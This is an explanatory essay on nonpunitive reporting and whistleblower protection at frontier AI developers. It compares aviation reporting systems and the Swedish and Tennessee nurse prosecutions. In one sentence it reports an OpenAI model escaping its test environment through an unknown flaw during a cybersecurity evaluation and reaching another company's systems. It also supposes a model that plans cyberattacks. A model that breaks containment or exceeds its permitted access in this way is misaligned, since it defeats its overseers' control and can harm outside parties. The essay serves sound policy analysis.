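# Nonpunitive reporting and whistleblower protection at AI developers

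## The two kinds of reporter and what each needs

Airlines, hospitals and nuclear plants, where a failure can kill people, have relied for decades on their own staff to report what goes wrong. Lawmakers and companies have begun to build similar arrangements for artificial intelligence. The arrangements come in two forms. Nonpunitive reporting spares people punishment, within stated limits, when they report their own errors or near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not). Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing or danger in an organisation one works for or with, to someone able to act on it. A "reporter" here is anyone who tells a company, a regulator or the public about a safety problem, whether or not they caused it.

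The employers most at issue are frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, identifies them by how much computation they use to train a single model. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, puts the threshold at 10^26 operations.

### Immunity and protection from retaliation

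Suppose an engineer at a frontier developer sets up a sealed computer environment for testing a new model and accidentally leaves an internet connection open overnight. The model doesn't use the connection, she closes it in the morning, and nobody else knows. If she reports the mistake, the company can look for the same fault in its other test environments. She hesitates because the mistake is her own, so she needs immunity, which is a promise not to punish the reported act.

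Now suppose an analyst on the same company's security team finds that outside contractors can copy the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. A director has told the team to leave this out of its report to the board. The analyst has done nothing wrong, so he needs protection from retaliation rather than immunity. Retaliation is harm done to someone for reporting, such as dismissal, demotion, loss of equity or a lawsuit. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the governor's request, defines whistleblower protections as legal safeguards that prohibit retaliation against people who report misconduct.

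A designer who confuses the two promises will leave one of these people unprotected. If the engineer has only a whistleblower's protection, the company may still dismiss her for the open connection, as long as its real reason is the error and not the report. *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), the EU's general whistleblower law, leaves this gap. Reporters remain liable under ordinary law for acts that are unrelated to the report or were not necessary for revealing the breach. Its preamble adds that employers may still make decisions that a report did not prompt, and it treats workers who report "their own honest mistakes" as a separate matter, left largely to the rules for aviation and shipping.

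The European Union's aviation rules, *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), are an example of immunity in law. They bar governments from bringing proceedings over inadvertent breaches that they know of only because someone reported them, and bar employers from penalising staff on the basis of what a reporter supplied. The immunity does not cover wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk. Safety specialists call this kind of policy a just culture.

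The promise not to punish an error and the promise to protect a reporter from retaliation also come from different parties. Only someone who could punish the error can promise not to, and each promise binds only the party that makes it. An employer's amnesty does not bind a prosecutor, and even the aviation regulation leaves national criminal law in place. In Kalmar, Sweden, a court convicted a nurse who had reported her own error. Protection from retaliation has to come mainly from the law, because the likely retaliator is the employer. The European Union directive bases this protection on the reporter's economic dependence on the organisation they report, so it does not cover bystanders who have no such dependence and therefore don't need it.

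One system can serve both kinds of reporter. The United States has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) funds it and NASA administers it. According to the FAA, pilots, controllers, mechanics and others may report when they "are involved in, or observe" an unsafe situation. The FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* lists two protections, confidentiality and limited immunity from enforcement. Confidentiality helps everyone who reports, while immunity matters only to those who broke a rule.

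### The reporter who took part

The case is harder when the person reporting wrongdoing also took part in it. Suppose an evaluator, under pressure to meet a launch date, reran a test for dangerous capabilities until the model passed, and recorded only the last result. His manager knew, and other teams did the same. Months later he reports the practice to a regulator. He is a whistleblower, but his own misconduct was deliberate.

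Reporters who were complicit in what they report are not rare. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines a random sample of 30 whistleblowers from public lists of notable cases between 1978 and 2020. Between 20% and 33% had been complicit in what they reported, a range that reflects cases in which the record was unclear. The sample is small and leans towards famous cases, so the figure is a rough guide at best, but anyone designing a reporting system should expect some reporters to be complicit.

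Protection from retaliation gives a reporter who took part in falsifying a test only half of what he wants. The company may not dismiss him for going to the regulator, but it can dismiss him for the falsified test, so a company that wants to retaliate can cite the test as its reason. Full immunity would go too far, because staff could falsify a result and escape the consequences by being the first to report it. But if he can expect no leniency, he will probably keep quiet, even though he knows better than anyone how the practice worked.

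Policies and proposals in other fields differ on how far a report should protect someone who took part in the misconduct. In competition law, the European Commission runs a leniency policy under which cartel members who come forward can escape or reduce their fines. The preamble to the European Union directive cites this policy as recognition of the value of insiders' reports. The policy is designed for companies, however, and may not suit an individual employee. *Trust, but Verify* (Snyder, Wentzel and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for overseeing high-risk biological research, is stricter and would allow no protection for a report in cases of negligence or deliberate misconduct. A policy can also protect the evaluator fully against punishment for reporting, while promising only that his report will count in his favour when the falsified test is dealt with.

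### Why the reports have to be voluntary

*The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*, a study of hospital incident reporting, gives two reasons for collecting reports of small failures. The first is that many near misses usually precede a serious accident and share its causes. The second is that first-hand witnesses can describe the conditions that led to an incident as nobody else can, though they soon forget the details.

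The European Union aviation regulation requires pilots, engineers, controllers and others to report listed types of occurrence within 72 hours. But a duty to report can be enforced only if someone else might discover the failure to report, and nobody saw the engineer leave the connection open. The regulation also requires voluntary systems alongside the mandatory ones and protects reporters equally in both, which suggests that its drafters did not expect the duty to be enough. The Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), written by an international group from industry and government, states that a safety information system "depends crucially on the willing participation of the workforce".

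Fear of punishment or blame is one reason people are unwilling to report. Another, according to *Assessment of nurse's perceived just culture*, is that health workers doubt a report will lead to any improvement. In Beri and Baker's sample of whistleblowers, at least 43% feared retaliation and at least 40% doubted that anyone would act. They all reported anyway, so the figures are weak evidence of how many others stayed silent because of the same worries. But they do suggest that protecting people who report will not produce reports if nobody acts on them.

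### Why AI makes the problem acute

Employees of AI developers see test results and security lapses before anyone else does. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, argue that the people who helped to create a model will often be the only ones with the information and expertise to identify its risks. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe a recent incident in which an OpenAI model used a previously unknown flaw to break out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. They conclude that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had seen the danger beforehand and told a government body.

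Outsiders can do less to fill the gap in AI than in some other industries. In finance, a determined analyst can sometimes detect a fraud from the outside, as Harry Markopolos did with Bernard Madoff's investment scheme. Beri and Baker cite the US securities regulator's figure that 62% of its whistleblowers were insiders, which means 38% were not. Outsiders can probe an AI model once it is on the market, but they cannot see unreleased models, internal test results or the controls on who may copy the weights.

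The outside testers and reviewers a company invites in also depend on that company. Sayidali and colleagues point out that a developer can revoke a tester's access. Reviewers need candid answers from staff, and *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) gives two reasons they may not get them. Employees may fear that talking to a reviewer breaches their confidentiality agreements, and research has found that people behave more dishonestly as a group when they share a reward. A successful launch or a rise in the company's value would be such a reward.

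When Bullock and Arnold wrote in mid-2025, the United States required almost no safety tests before release, outside audits or incident reports. Kodama and Chen describe rules in California and the EU that now cover incident reporting, model evaluation and risk management at frontier developers. These rules give regulators much more information, but much of it comes from the companies themselves, so a regulator may need someone inside to point out that a filing is false or incomplete.

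Legal protection is also uncertain because many of the dangers that worry AI employees break no rule. In a hypothetical from Bullock and Arnold, a routine internal test shows that a new model, with a little manipulation, will plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. The company, racing its competitors, adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to evade, releases the model and misdescribes the test results in public. It is doubtful whether the company has broken the law at this point, though a prosecutor might find a charge that fits after a disaster. An employee who is protected only when reporting a violation therefore cannot know whether they are protected. Current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this complaint in their 2024 "Right to Warn" letter. SB 53 has since extended protection to some reports of danger even where no law has been broken, but Gantt,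 a law student writing for the blog OnLabor, notes that it covers only certain safety staff and only very large harms.

Much of this case is argument and analogy, and some of its proponents campaign for whistleblower laws. Beri and Baker's cases come from 15 industries and end in 2020, before the disputes at today's AI companies. The claim about who holds the information is still hard to dispute, because the companies keep most of it confidential.

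### What makes a report a protected one

A whistleblower law covers only reports that meet its conditions on who reports, what they report, to whom and with what belief. Lawyers call such a report a protected disclosure. The first two conditions are called personal scope and material scope, which *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) explains as "who can report?" and "what can be reported".

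A law may cover the reporter but not the subject of the report, or the reverse. The security analyst, as an employee, is within the personal scope of almost any such law, but his report may be outside the material scope if no rule required the company to guard its weights. An outside evaluator may have the opposite problem. Gitau and colleagues studied a bill before the US Congress and found that its material scope was broad, but that it would probably leave out researchers at independent testing organisations, who often have no contract of their own with the developer.

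Laws use two similar-sounding tests of a reporter's belief. The reasonable belief test is met if a person with the reporter's knowledge could have believed the report, whatever the reporter's motive. The good faith test requires the reporter to be sincere, and some laws have also treated it as a test of motive. If the analyst has long disliked his director, he passes the first test easily but may fail the second. The European Union directive takes the first approach and protects reporters who are honestly mistaken, whatever their motives, but not those who knowingly report falsehoods.

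Reporters also differ in how far they reveal themselves. In confidential reporting, the recipient knows the reporter's identity and protects it, while in anonymous reporting nobody knows it. Anonymity makes retaliation harder, but it can leave an investigator with nobody to question, and it fits poorly with immunity because the company doesn't know whom to exempt from punishment. Anonymity may also fail in practice, because a report's contents can point to its source. If only three people had access to a test result, a report that includes it narrows the search to those three. The confidentiality duty in the European Union directive therefore covers the reporter's name and any other information from which someone could deduce their identity.

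### Four interests and two ways to fail

Any design has to balance the interests of four parties, including reporters, who want to keep their jobs, equity and reputations. Beri and Baker found retaliation in 57% to 67% of their cases and career damage in 43% to 57%.

People harmed by a failure, or at risk from it, want the danger removed. They may also want to know what happened and to see someone held accountable, and every grant of immunity takes away some of that.

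The employer has a legitimate interest in protecting its trade secrets and in disciplining staff who deserve it. It also owes fairness to the colleague named in a report, who may be innocent. Under the European Union directive, that colleague keeps the presumption of innocence and the right to be heard.

The public wants safety information to reach someone who can use it, but does not benefit from every disclosure. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the legal research institute LawAI, warns that a law protecting all disclosures about frontier models would let a company obtain a rival's weights by hiring one of its engineers. Such a law could also protect the publication of details that help hostile groups reproduce a dangerous capability.

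When reporters have too little protection, they may stay silent. The engineer says nothing about the open connection, and the next model to find one may use it. But if protection goes too far, people can use reports to escape the consequences of misconduct, carry secrets to a competitor or injure a rival. Too much protection can also discourage reporting, because staff who watch a reckless colleague go unpunished have less reason to trust the system with their own reports. The Global Aviation Information Network argued that a blanket amnesty for all unsafe acts would lack credibility with employees. In a foreword to its guide, the psychologist James Reason faulted the "no-blame" cultures of the 1990s for failing to confront people who wilfully and repeatedly took dangerous risks.

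A designer faces several choices, in rough order. The first are what immunity to promise for self-reported errors, where protected error ends and punishable misconduct begins, and how to guard against false and self-serving reports. The designer must then consider the law that already applies in the United States, the EU and Britain, and any contracts that may bar a reporter from speaking or permit a leak. A company can build its internal channel within those limits, and a regulator can decide how to treat a company that reports its own incident. Both then need a way to check whether the system works.

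## The Kalmar nurse, who reported her own error and was convicted

In May 2002 a nurse in Kalmar, a town in south-east Sweden, mixed a drip at ten times the intended strength, and a baby died. She told her hospital that she might have made a mistake. Over the next four years three courts found her guilty of a crime. Safety specialists have treated the case as a warning, and *Line Drawing* (Darby, 2012) notes that the safety researcher Sidney Dekker organised the second edition of his book *Just Culture* around it. The evidence does not establish that the state punished her for reporting.

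### The mistake and the report

The baby, a three-month-old girl, had recurring spasms. Her treatment was a drip of Xylocard, a brand of the drug lidocaine, at 4 milligrams per millilitre (mg/ml). The hospital kept two strengths of Xylocard side by side in a cabinet. Dekker (2007) explains in a journal article on the case that two 5 ml packages of the weaker product, at 20 mg/ml, contain 200 mg, which makes 4 mg/ml in a 50 ml drip. The nurse used two 5 ml ampoules of the stronger product, at 200 mg/ml, which contained 2,000 mg and made a drip of 40 mg/ml.

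A colleague checked the nurse's calculation but did not see the empty ampoules. Staff on the children's ward checked it again when the baby moved there, but nobody found the error. The baby soon had trouble breathing and more spasms. Her paediatrician suspected that she was getting too little Xylocard and ordered extra doses. The baby died about half an hour after the ward connected the drip.

The nurse came forward on her own, though accounts differ on when. Ragnar Olegård, a neonatologist who advised Sweden's National Board of Health and Welfare, wrote in the medical journal Läkartidningen (2006) that she lay awake the night after the mistake, began to suspect it and told the treating doctor. In her written report to her superior, which Dekker quotes, she describes waking in the night with the thought that an ampoule normally holds 1,000 mg, and learning of the death only when she returned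 to work. The legal scholar Wahlberg (2019) writes in *Skäligt straffansvar för misstag inom medicinsk vård och behandling*, an article on criminal liability for medical mistakes, that the nurse checked the packages the next day, after hearing that the baby had died. In all three accounts, her report came too late to save the child and could only help the hospital prevent another death.

Dekker adds that she was following the hospital's reporting procedure. Neither he, Olegård nor Wahlberg mentions anyone promising her immunity.

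### How the case reached the prosecutor

No source shows that the nurse's report caused the charge. According to Dekker, an anonymous source at the hospital went to a local newspaper soon after she had reported, and the local prosecutor happened to read the story. Only Dekker describes the case reaching the prosecutor this way. Sweden's Supreme Court, Högsta domstolen (2006), mentioned neither her report nor the newspaper in its judgment. The informant may have learned of the mistake from her report or in some other way.

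Olegård was struck that the Kalmar prosecutor charged the nurse without waiting for the health authorities. Hospitals had to report serious injuries under lex Maria, a rule dating from 1937. The National Board of Health and Welfare would then investigate, and in a case like this a disciplinary board would normally give the nurse a warning. According to The Local's *Nurse appeal fails in baby death case*, the nurse objected on appeal that the police had started work before the National Board could look at what happened, and that everyone had focused on her from the outset.

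Waiting might not have kept her out of court. Lex Maria originally required hospitals to notify the police as well, until lawmakers removed that duty in 1983, according to a history of the rule in Läkartidningen. But Lena Holmqvist, a lecturer in criminal law, explained in the same journal after the judgment that the National Board and the disciplinary board each still had to refer a case for prosecution if they suspected more than a minor offence. Patients and relatives could also go to the police. A Swedish nurse who reported a fatal error therefore could not be sure that the matter would stay within the health system, even if nobody spoke to a newspaper.

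### What the courts decided

In December 2003, Kalmar District Court convicted the nurse of causing another person's death through negligence, which English-language reports call manslaughter, and gave her a suspended sentence. Both sides appealed, the nurse to clear her name and the prosecutor to have a fine added. Läkartidningen's *Även hovrätten fäller sjuksköterska för vållande till annans död* (2005) reports that the Göta Court of Appeal upheld the conviction and added 50 day-fines, which are scaled to income. The Supreme Court left that result in place on 19 April 2006, in case B 2328-05.

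The Supreme Court held that the existence of a separate disciplinary procedure for health workers had no bearing on whether she was guilty of a crime. Holmqvist explains that the disciplinary board had to pause its case once someone faced possible prosecution, so that nobody received both a sentence and a warning.

Under Swedish law, a lapse from normal care is a crime only if it is blameworthy enough, considering all the circumstances, to count as punishable negligence. The Supreme Court expected more care in dangerous work, and particular care with a potent drug meant for an infant. The nurse had 25 years' experience, mostly in intensive care. She had just come on shift, the ward was well staffed, and she was not rushed. The court found that she would have discovered the error if she had read the note in the drug record more carefully, calculated more carefully or considered whether the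 strength was plausible.

The hospital's own practices had made the mistake easier. The Court of Appeal found that doctors had no clear routine for giving a written order to the nurse who would mix a drip, and that some notes lacked the doctor's signature required by national rules. Two wards that shared patients also prepared Xylocard in different ways, which increased the risk of a mix-up. But the court also noted that the two strengths came in different packages, and that the stronger one had its concentration printed on a cerise background. The Supreme Court agreed that the hospital's failings were serious, but held that they did not limit the nurse's own duty to check. It held that her negligence was punishable on the grounds of patients' security and their confidence in health care.

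The nurse had explained her mistake differently at different stages. The court thought that she was looking for an explanation after the event rather than describing what she remembered, and that nobody could be certain why she had acted as she did. It found only that she had taken, seen or calculated something wrongly, which was enough to convict her because any of those mistakes would have been negligent. A hospital trying to prevent another death needs to know which mistake it was, because storing the two strengths apart might stop someone from picking up the wrong box but would not prevent a miscalculation.

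The trial helped keep the cause unclear, but it was already unclear in the nurse's first written report. She recalled reading 20 mg/ml on the ampoule, then noted that no such ampoules existed. Dekker observes that people often cannot say how they made an error. Someone can admit this in a safety report, but is under pressure to produce an explanation when facing a conviction.

### Dekker's account and the judgment

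Dekker, whom the nurse helped with his article, argues that the courts picked one person out of a long chain of events and blamed her for all of it. The record supports him on several points. The Supreme Court acknowledged the hospital's failings and then set them aside, and it appealed to public confidence. Dekker also complains that the press came to describe her as the nurse who "gave" the overdose, when she had only mixed it. The Local's *Nurse's baby death conviction confirmed* makes this error.

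Dekker is less reliable on what the court thought she intended. The Supreme Court found that she had meant to prepare a drip of 4 mg/ml, based on the label she put on the syringe and the figure she gave to two colleagues. Dekker writes instead that the judges could not rule out that she had acted knowingly or on purpose, and he compares the court's picture of her to Eve choosing to sin. Holmqvist writes that a Swedish court must resolve any doubt in the defendant's favour, so the judges assessed the mildest version of events and the uncertainty about her explanations did her no direct harm.

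Dekker's translations also make the court seem harsher on some points and sillier on others. The judges wrote that the nurse's explanations did not appear to reflect what she remembered, but Dekker has them conclude that the explanations "cannot" do so. He also writes "so clumsy" where the judges called her conduct so blameworthy that it was punishable. This makes the court easier to condemn because it suggests that clumsiness was punishable, when the court had said that ordinary carelessness was not enough.

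Dekker's larger complaint is that everyone else went free. That is true as far as anyone has shown, but the judgment did not require it. Holmqvist points out that several people can be guilty of causing the same death. The nurse's conviction would not have prevented a prosecutor from charging whoever was responsible for the hospital's routines.

### Lost reports, equal law and patients' trust

Shortly before the Supreme Court ruled, Olegård warned that Swedish health care would change profoundly if direct prosecution of such mistakes became the practice. He wrote that prevention would suffer unless staff felt able to admit errors without fearing a criminal trial. A lawyer for the nurses' union had already predicted "a more silent health service".

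The evidence for this prediction is thin. Dekker's article *Just culture: who gets to draw the line?*, which is separate from his book, cites a 50% fall in incident reports after air traffic controllers were prosecuted over a near miss, but that figure is second-hand and from another industry. Wahlberg cites Swedish research that found the risk of prosecution makes people less willing to report. Neither gives figures for Swedish hospitals before and after the Kalmar case, and none turned up elsewhere, although the official statistics on lex Maria reports might include some.

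Defenders of the conviction argue first from equality before the law. The offence applies to anyone who negligently causes a death, with no exception for hospital staff, and Holmqvist saw no alternative for the Supreme Court. Patients also have to trust people whose work they cannot check, and may trust them less if a fatal mistake has no public consequence.

The dead child's family has the strongest claim to be heard. The Supreme Court did not record what the Kalmar parents wanted. Olegård opposed the prosecution but thought that relatives in such cases should receive substantial compensation from insurance or public funds, in recognition of their suffering. That would meet part of their claim without a trial, but some parents also want someone to answer for what happened, and compensation would not satisfy them.

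One such couple's daughter, born about 15 weeks early, died at a Stockholm children's hospital in 2008. Justitiekanslern, the government's chief legal officer, later recounted that the parents went to the police. The National Board of Health and Welfare found no malpractice, but a prosecutor charged a doctor with manslaughter, according to The Local's *Doc acquitted of having caused baby's death* (2011). The doctor was cleared more than three years after the death. The criminal investigation had hindered the safety investigation. Läkartidningen reported that the police had forbidden an assistant nurse to discuss the case, so she gave the National Board a written statement but no interview.

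### Swedish law since the judgment

Sweden passed a Patient Safety Act in 2010 and has abolished the disciplinary warnings that Olegård described as the normal outcome. In Wahlberg's 2019 account, the health inspectorate can criticise individuals, and health workers can be put on probation or lose their licences. Health workers can also still be prosecuted for negligent mistakes, so a nurse who made the Kalmar mistake today could face the same charge. Prosecutions are very rare, and after the Stockholm case the authorities assigned health cases to specialist prosecutors.

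Wahlberg accepts that courts must apply the law equally to health workers, but she argues that lawmakers deciding what the law should be can still ask whether the usual reasons for punishment apply. One such reason is that the person is to blame. A careful nurse might have avoided any particular slip, but nobody avoids every slip over a career of countless procedures. Wahlberg doubts that a person deserves punishment for an error that is statistically bound to happen to someone doing necessary work. She is also troubled by the Supreme Court's appeal to public confidence, because it suggests that the judges based the standard on how safe society wants care to be rather than on what a person can achieve.

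The other reason is prevention. The threat of punishment may deter deliberate wrongdoing, but it does little to prevent unintended mistakes, and it may discourage reporting or encourage defensive treatment. A suspended sentence does not take the nurse off the ward, while losing her licence would. Wahlberg concludes that the reasons for punishing some mistakes are very weak. She does not say exactly which mistakes the law should exempt, and she wants patients to have better means of redress where the case for punishment is strong.

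### RaDonda Vaught

In a similar case in Tennessee in December 2017, RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, injected 75-year-old Charlene Murphey with a paralysing drug instead of a sedative. Patient Safety Learning's *Guilty verdict for nurse RaDonda Vaught's dosing mistake could cost lives* recounts that Vaught told the doctors as soon as she realised, and made a full report within hours. Murphey died the next day. The hospital left the error out when it reported the death to the county medical examiner. In 2018 an anonymous tip led to a federal investigation, and Vaught was later indicted. KFF Health News' *Nurse Convicted of Neglect and Negligent Homicide for Fatal Drug Error* (2022) reported that a jury convicted her in March 2022 of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. She received three years' probation.

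In Tennessee, as in Dekker's account of Kalmar, an anonymous informant took the case outside the hospital. Vaught's conduct was easier to criticise, because she had overridden a safeguard on the drug cabinet and missed several warnings. The state nursing board revoked her licence, whereas the Kalmar nurse kept hers. *Is a Healthcare Infection a Medical Error?* quotes a nursing association as saying that Murphey's family had not wanted Vaught charged. Vaught had been candid with the nursing board and federal investigators, and prosecutors could use what she had told them.

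### A promise binds only the body that makes it

Several bodies had power over the Kalmar nurse, and none could make a decision that bound the others. The hospital could decide whether to keep her on, but it could not control the prosecutor. Even a finding in her favour by the health authorities would not have protected her, as the Stockholm doctor discovered.

Like the hospital, an AI company can speak only for itself. Its amnesty for the engineer who left the connection open would not bind a prosecutor or an outside company that the model had harmed. If the company describes reports only as "nonpunitive" in its policy, some staff will reasonably assume they have more protection than they do. The policy should specify that the promise comes from the company and not from prosecutors or outside parties.

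A designer also has to decide whether to protect the report or the act it describes. Holmqvist suggested that Sweden might learn from Denmark, where the authorities cannot use a person's own report against them, though the protection does not apply if somebody else reports the event. If Dekker's account of how the prosecutor learned of the case is right, such a rule might have kept the nurse's written report out of court but would not have stopped the prosecution.

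Protection for the act itself has to come from the state, as it does in European aviation, but the state still controls the exceptions. *Just Culture*'s chapter *Retributive and Restorative Just Cultures* describes an earlier aviation directive that barred proceedings against reporters except in cases of gross negligence and left national authorities to define the term. Those authorities may define it broadly. In an earlier Swedish case that Wahlberg describes, a nurse switched off the alarm on a dialysis system while trying to switch it on, and three patients died. The appeal court called her negligence gross, partly because she had not told a supervisor or technician that she had touched the switches.

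## Deciding what immunity to promise for self-reported errors

Aviation regulators and airlines have spent fifty years working out what to promise people who report their own mistakes. A regulator can agree not to use a report as evidence, or not to penalise the mistake at all, even if it learns about the mistake from someone else. An employer can agree not to discipline the reporter, and whoever receives the report can agree to keep the reporter's name secret. The American and European systems combine these promises differently, and their designers have changed the combinations several times.

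### Why NASA receives the reports

On 1 December 1974 a Trans World Airlines jet approaching Washington flew into a mountain in northern Virginia, killing 92 people. Connell (2016), who directed NASA's reporting system, recounts that six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood air traffic control in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain. The FAA heard about the near miss, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

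The FAA set up a reporting programme in the spring of 1975, and it failed. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, a legal history by Eisenbraun (1980), attributes the failure largely to distrust. Pilots and controllers believed that the FAA had manipulated or left out data they gave it for an earlier study of near collisions. Reporting an error also meant confessing to the agency that could fine them or suspend their licences.

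The FAA had already offered to waive disciplinary action under its own reporting programme, but this promise of immunity was not enough while people distrusted the agency. In August 1975 the FAA therefore agreed that NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, would collect and analyse the reports. Pilots' and controllers' organisations agreed to recommend the new system to their members, and the number of reports rose about tenfold, according to Eisenbraun.

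### Why the FAA narrowed the immunity in 1979

The system that opened in April 1976 offered far more immunity than today's. If anyone reported an incident within five days, the FAA waived disciplinary action against everyone involved, so a pilot could describe a controller's mistake without exposing the controller to punishment. The FAA had 45 days to ask NASA whether a report existed. If NASA had one, the FAA dropped its investigation, and if the FAA missed the deadline, the waiver applied anyway. The scheme did not cover accidents or crimes, and the FAA could still punish recklessness, gross negligence or wilful misconduct if it had its own evidence.

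In March 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, proposed to abolish the waiver and only keep reporters' names secret. He told Congress that the immunity had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, a period in which the FAA completed 324. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. Bond also argued that reporters no longer needed the waiver because NASA had proved it could protect their identities.

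His critics disputed how much the waiver had hurt enforcement. Congressman John Burton, whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, found that about 28% of the blocked actions had failed because the FAA did not query NASA within 45 days. He traced another 40% to faults in the FAA's equipment or procedures. The reporting system's managers checked about 3,300 of the FAA's queries from 1978 and found a matching report for only 175. The waiver did not apply in 21 of those cases because the act was deliberate or otherwise excluded, but FAA staff had apparently not known this.

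The critics could also point to a precedent. From 1968 to 1971 the FAA had collected reports of near misses under a promise of immunity. It withdrew the promise after about a year, reports fell sharply, and the agency abandoned the scheme. This account comes from testimony by opponents of Bond's plan, and Eisenbraun doesn't say how many reports there were.

The two sides compromised later in 1979. The FAA kept the waiver, but only for the person who filed the report, who now had to prove having filed it. Each person could use the waiver only once, and the FAA could finish its investigation and record a violation. In return, reporters got ten days to file instead of five, and the FAA put into regulation its promise not to use the reports.

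Reporting grew after immunity was limited to the person who filed the report. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) describes an increase from about 3,000 reports a year to 32,000. Some of that growth may be duplication, as Eisenbraun predicted, since two pilots in the same cockpit now each had a reason to file. The totals also don't show whether people became more guarded about describing one another's mistakes. Still, the outcome suggests that a regulator can restrict immunity to the reporter without destroying a reporting system, at least where people trust the body that receives the reports.

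### What the American system promises today

The current rules, in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), ban the use of reports in enforcement actions and waive penalties. Under the ban, the FAA also will not use information derived from a report, and it does not ask NASA for reports that could identify anyone. The FAA's document is only guidance, but section 91.25 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, makes the ban binding. The ban's only exceptions are accidents and crimes, so it protects even a late report of a deliberate violation.

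The waiver matters when the FAA learns of a violation in some other way. It may then still find that the person broke the rules, but it will not impose a fine or suspend their certificate if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or conduct showing that the person lacks the qualifications or competence for the job.
- The FAA has not found, in any enforcement action, that the person committed another violation in the previous five years.
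- The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or within ten days of when they knew or should have known of it.

The FAA justifies the waiver by treating a report as a sign of a constructive attitude, which makes further violations less likely. That reasoning explains why the waiver excludes deliberate acts and recent offenders. The waiver excludes incompetence for a different reason, which is that a pilot who cannot fly safely remains dangerous even if they report their errors willingly.

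The FAA added the alternative starting point for the ten days in 2011. According to AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, a pilot often first heard of a problem when an inspector telephoned several weeks after the flight, when the deadline had already passed. Some officials were granting the waiver anyway, and the FAA wrote that practice into its rules.

### One pilot's report

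Suppose an airline pilot misreads an instruction and climbs 600 feet above her assigned altitude. No other aircraft is near. Four days later she reports the error to NASA through its website.

NASA first checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. It describes neither, so an analyst reads it and may telephone her for details. NASA then date-stamps the strip of the form with her name on it, returns it to her and keeps no copy. It also deletes anything else in the report that could identify her or anyone she mentions. If nobody else tells the FAA about the climb, nothing further happens to her.

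But suppose the FAA learns of the climb from air traffic control. It cannot obtain her report, but the radar recording is enough evidence. It finds that she broke the rules and would normally suspend her certificate. She produces the stamped strip. Her mistake was inadvertent, caused no accident and did not suggest incompetence, her record is clean, and she filed in time, so the FAA records the violation but does not suspend her certificate. She keeps flying, but she cannot use the waiver again for the next five years.

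If the pilot had climbed deliberately, the FAA could have suspended her based on the radar recording, but still not based on her report. If she had hit another aircraft, NASA would have forwarded the report, with her name on it, to the FAA and the accident investigators. NASA tells people not to send it such reports. The system therefore protects pilots least when the harm is greatest, and a pilot has to know the exclusions before she writes anything down.

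The waiver also binds only the FAA. Her airline could still discipline her for the climb if it learned of it.

### Bringing the employer into the promise

The Aviation Safety Action Program, which airlines join voluntarily, addresses that gap. An airline, the FAA and usually a union sign an agreement, and employees then send reports to a joint committee. Each party has a representative on the committee, which accepts a report only by consensus, according to the trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights. If the committee accepts a report, the FAA will generally take no action against the reporter, and the committee will typically work out how to correct the problem. If the committee rejects it, the FAA may pursue the violation.

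The programme excludes crime, drug or alcohol use, deliberate falsification, and intentional disregard for safety. It is more generous with "sole-source" reports, where all the FAA's evidence of the event comes from the report. The committee can accept these even if they arrive late. The FAA gives up little as a result, because it would have had no case without the report.

A joint committee can fix problems that an anonymous database cannot, because its members know which airline, crew and procedure were involved. But unlike NASA's system, it depends on the airline and its union continuing to agree. Between about 2006 and 2008, the programmes at several American airlines lapsed because management and pilots' unions could not agree on when the company could discipline someone who had reported.

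### Denmark's law, and how far reporting rose

Denmark put its promise of immunity into law. *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), an account by an official of the Danish aviation authority, begins in 1997, when freedom of information law forced the authority to disclose the contents of its reports. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level. In 2000 the head of the air traffic controllers' association said on national television that her members were not reporting aircraft that had flown too close together, because they feared punishment and exposure. Parliament unanimously passed a new law in May 2001, and the reporting system opened that August.

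Under the law, aviation staff must report listed types of event and can be fined if they don't. Those who report within 72 hours are immune from prosecution and discipline, except in cases of accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. The authority may not release the reports to the press or public, and anyone who breaches their confidentiality commits an offence.

Accounts of Denmark's aviation reporting system differ on whether immunity protects the act or only the report. Denmark's conference paper *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) states only that nobody can be prosecuted on the basis of a report they filed. Peter Nørbjerg, who headed incident investigation at Naviair, the Danish air traffic control company, describes wider protection in *Second Workshop on the Investigation and Reporting of Incidents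 and Accidents* (compiled by Hayhurst and Holloway, 2003). He writes that if a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller is safe as long as they report it too. That protects the controller even though the authorities could have learned of the mistake from the pilot.

A controller who reports an error can still face consequences despite the immunity. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) explains that Naviair's investigators will give a reporter's name to management if the report raises doubts about competence, or in cases of gross negligence or substance abuse. Naviair may then retrain the controller, restrict their duties or withdraw their certification. It does so for safety rather than as punishment, but losing certification may still feel like punishment to the controller.

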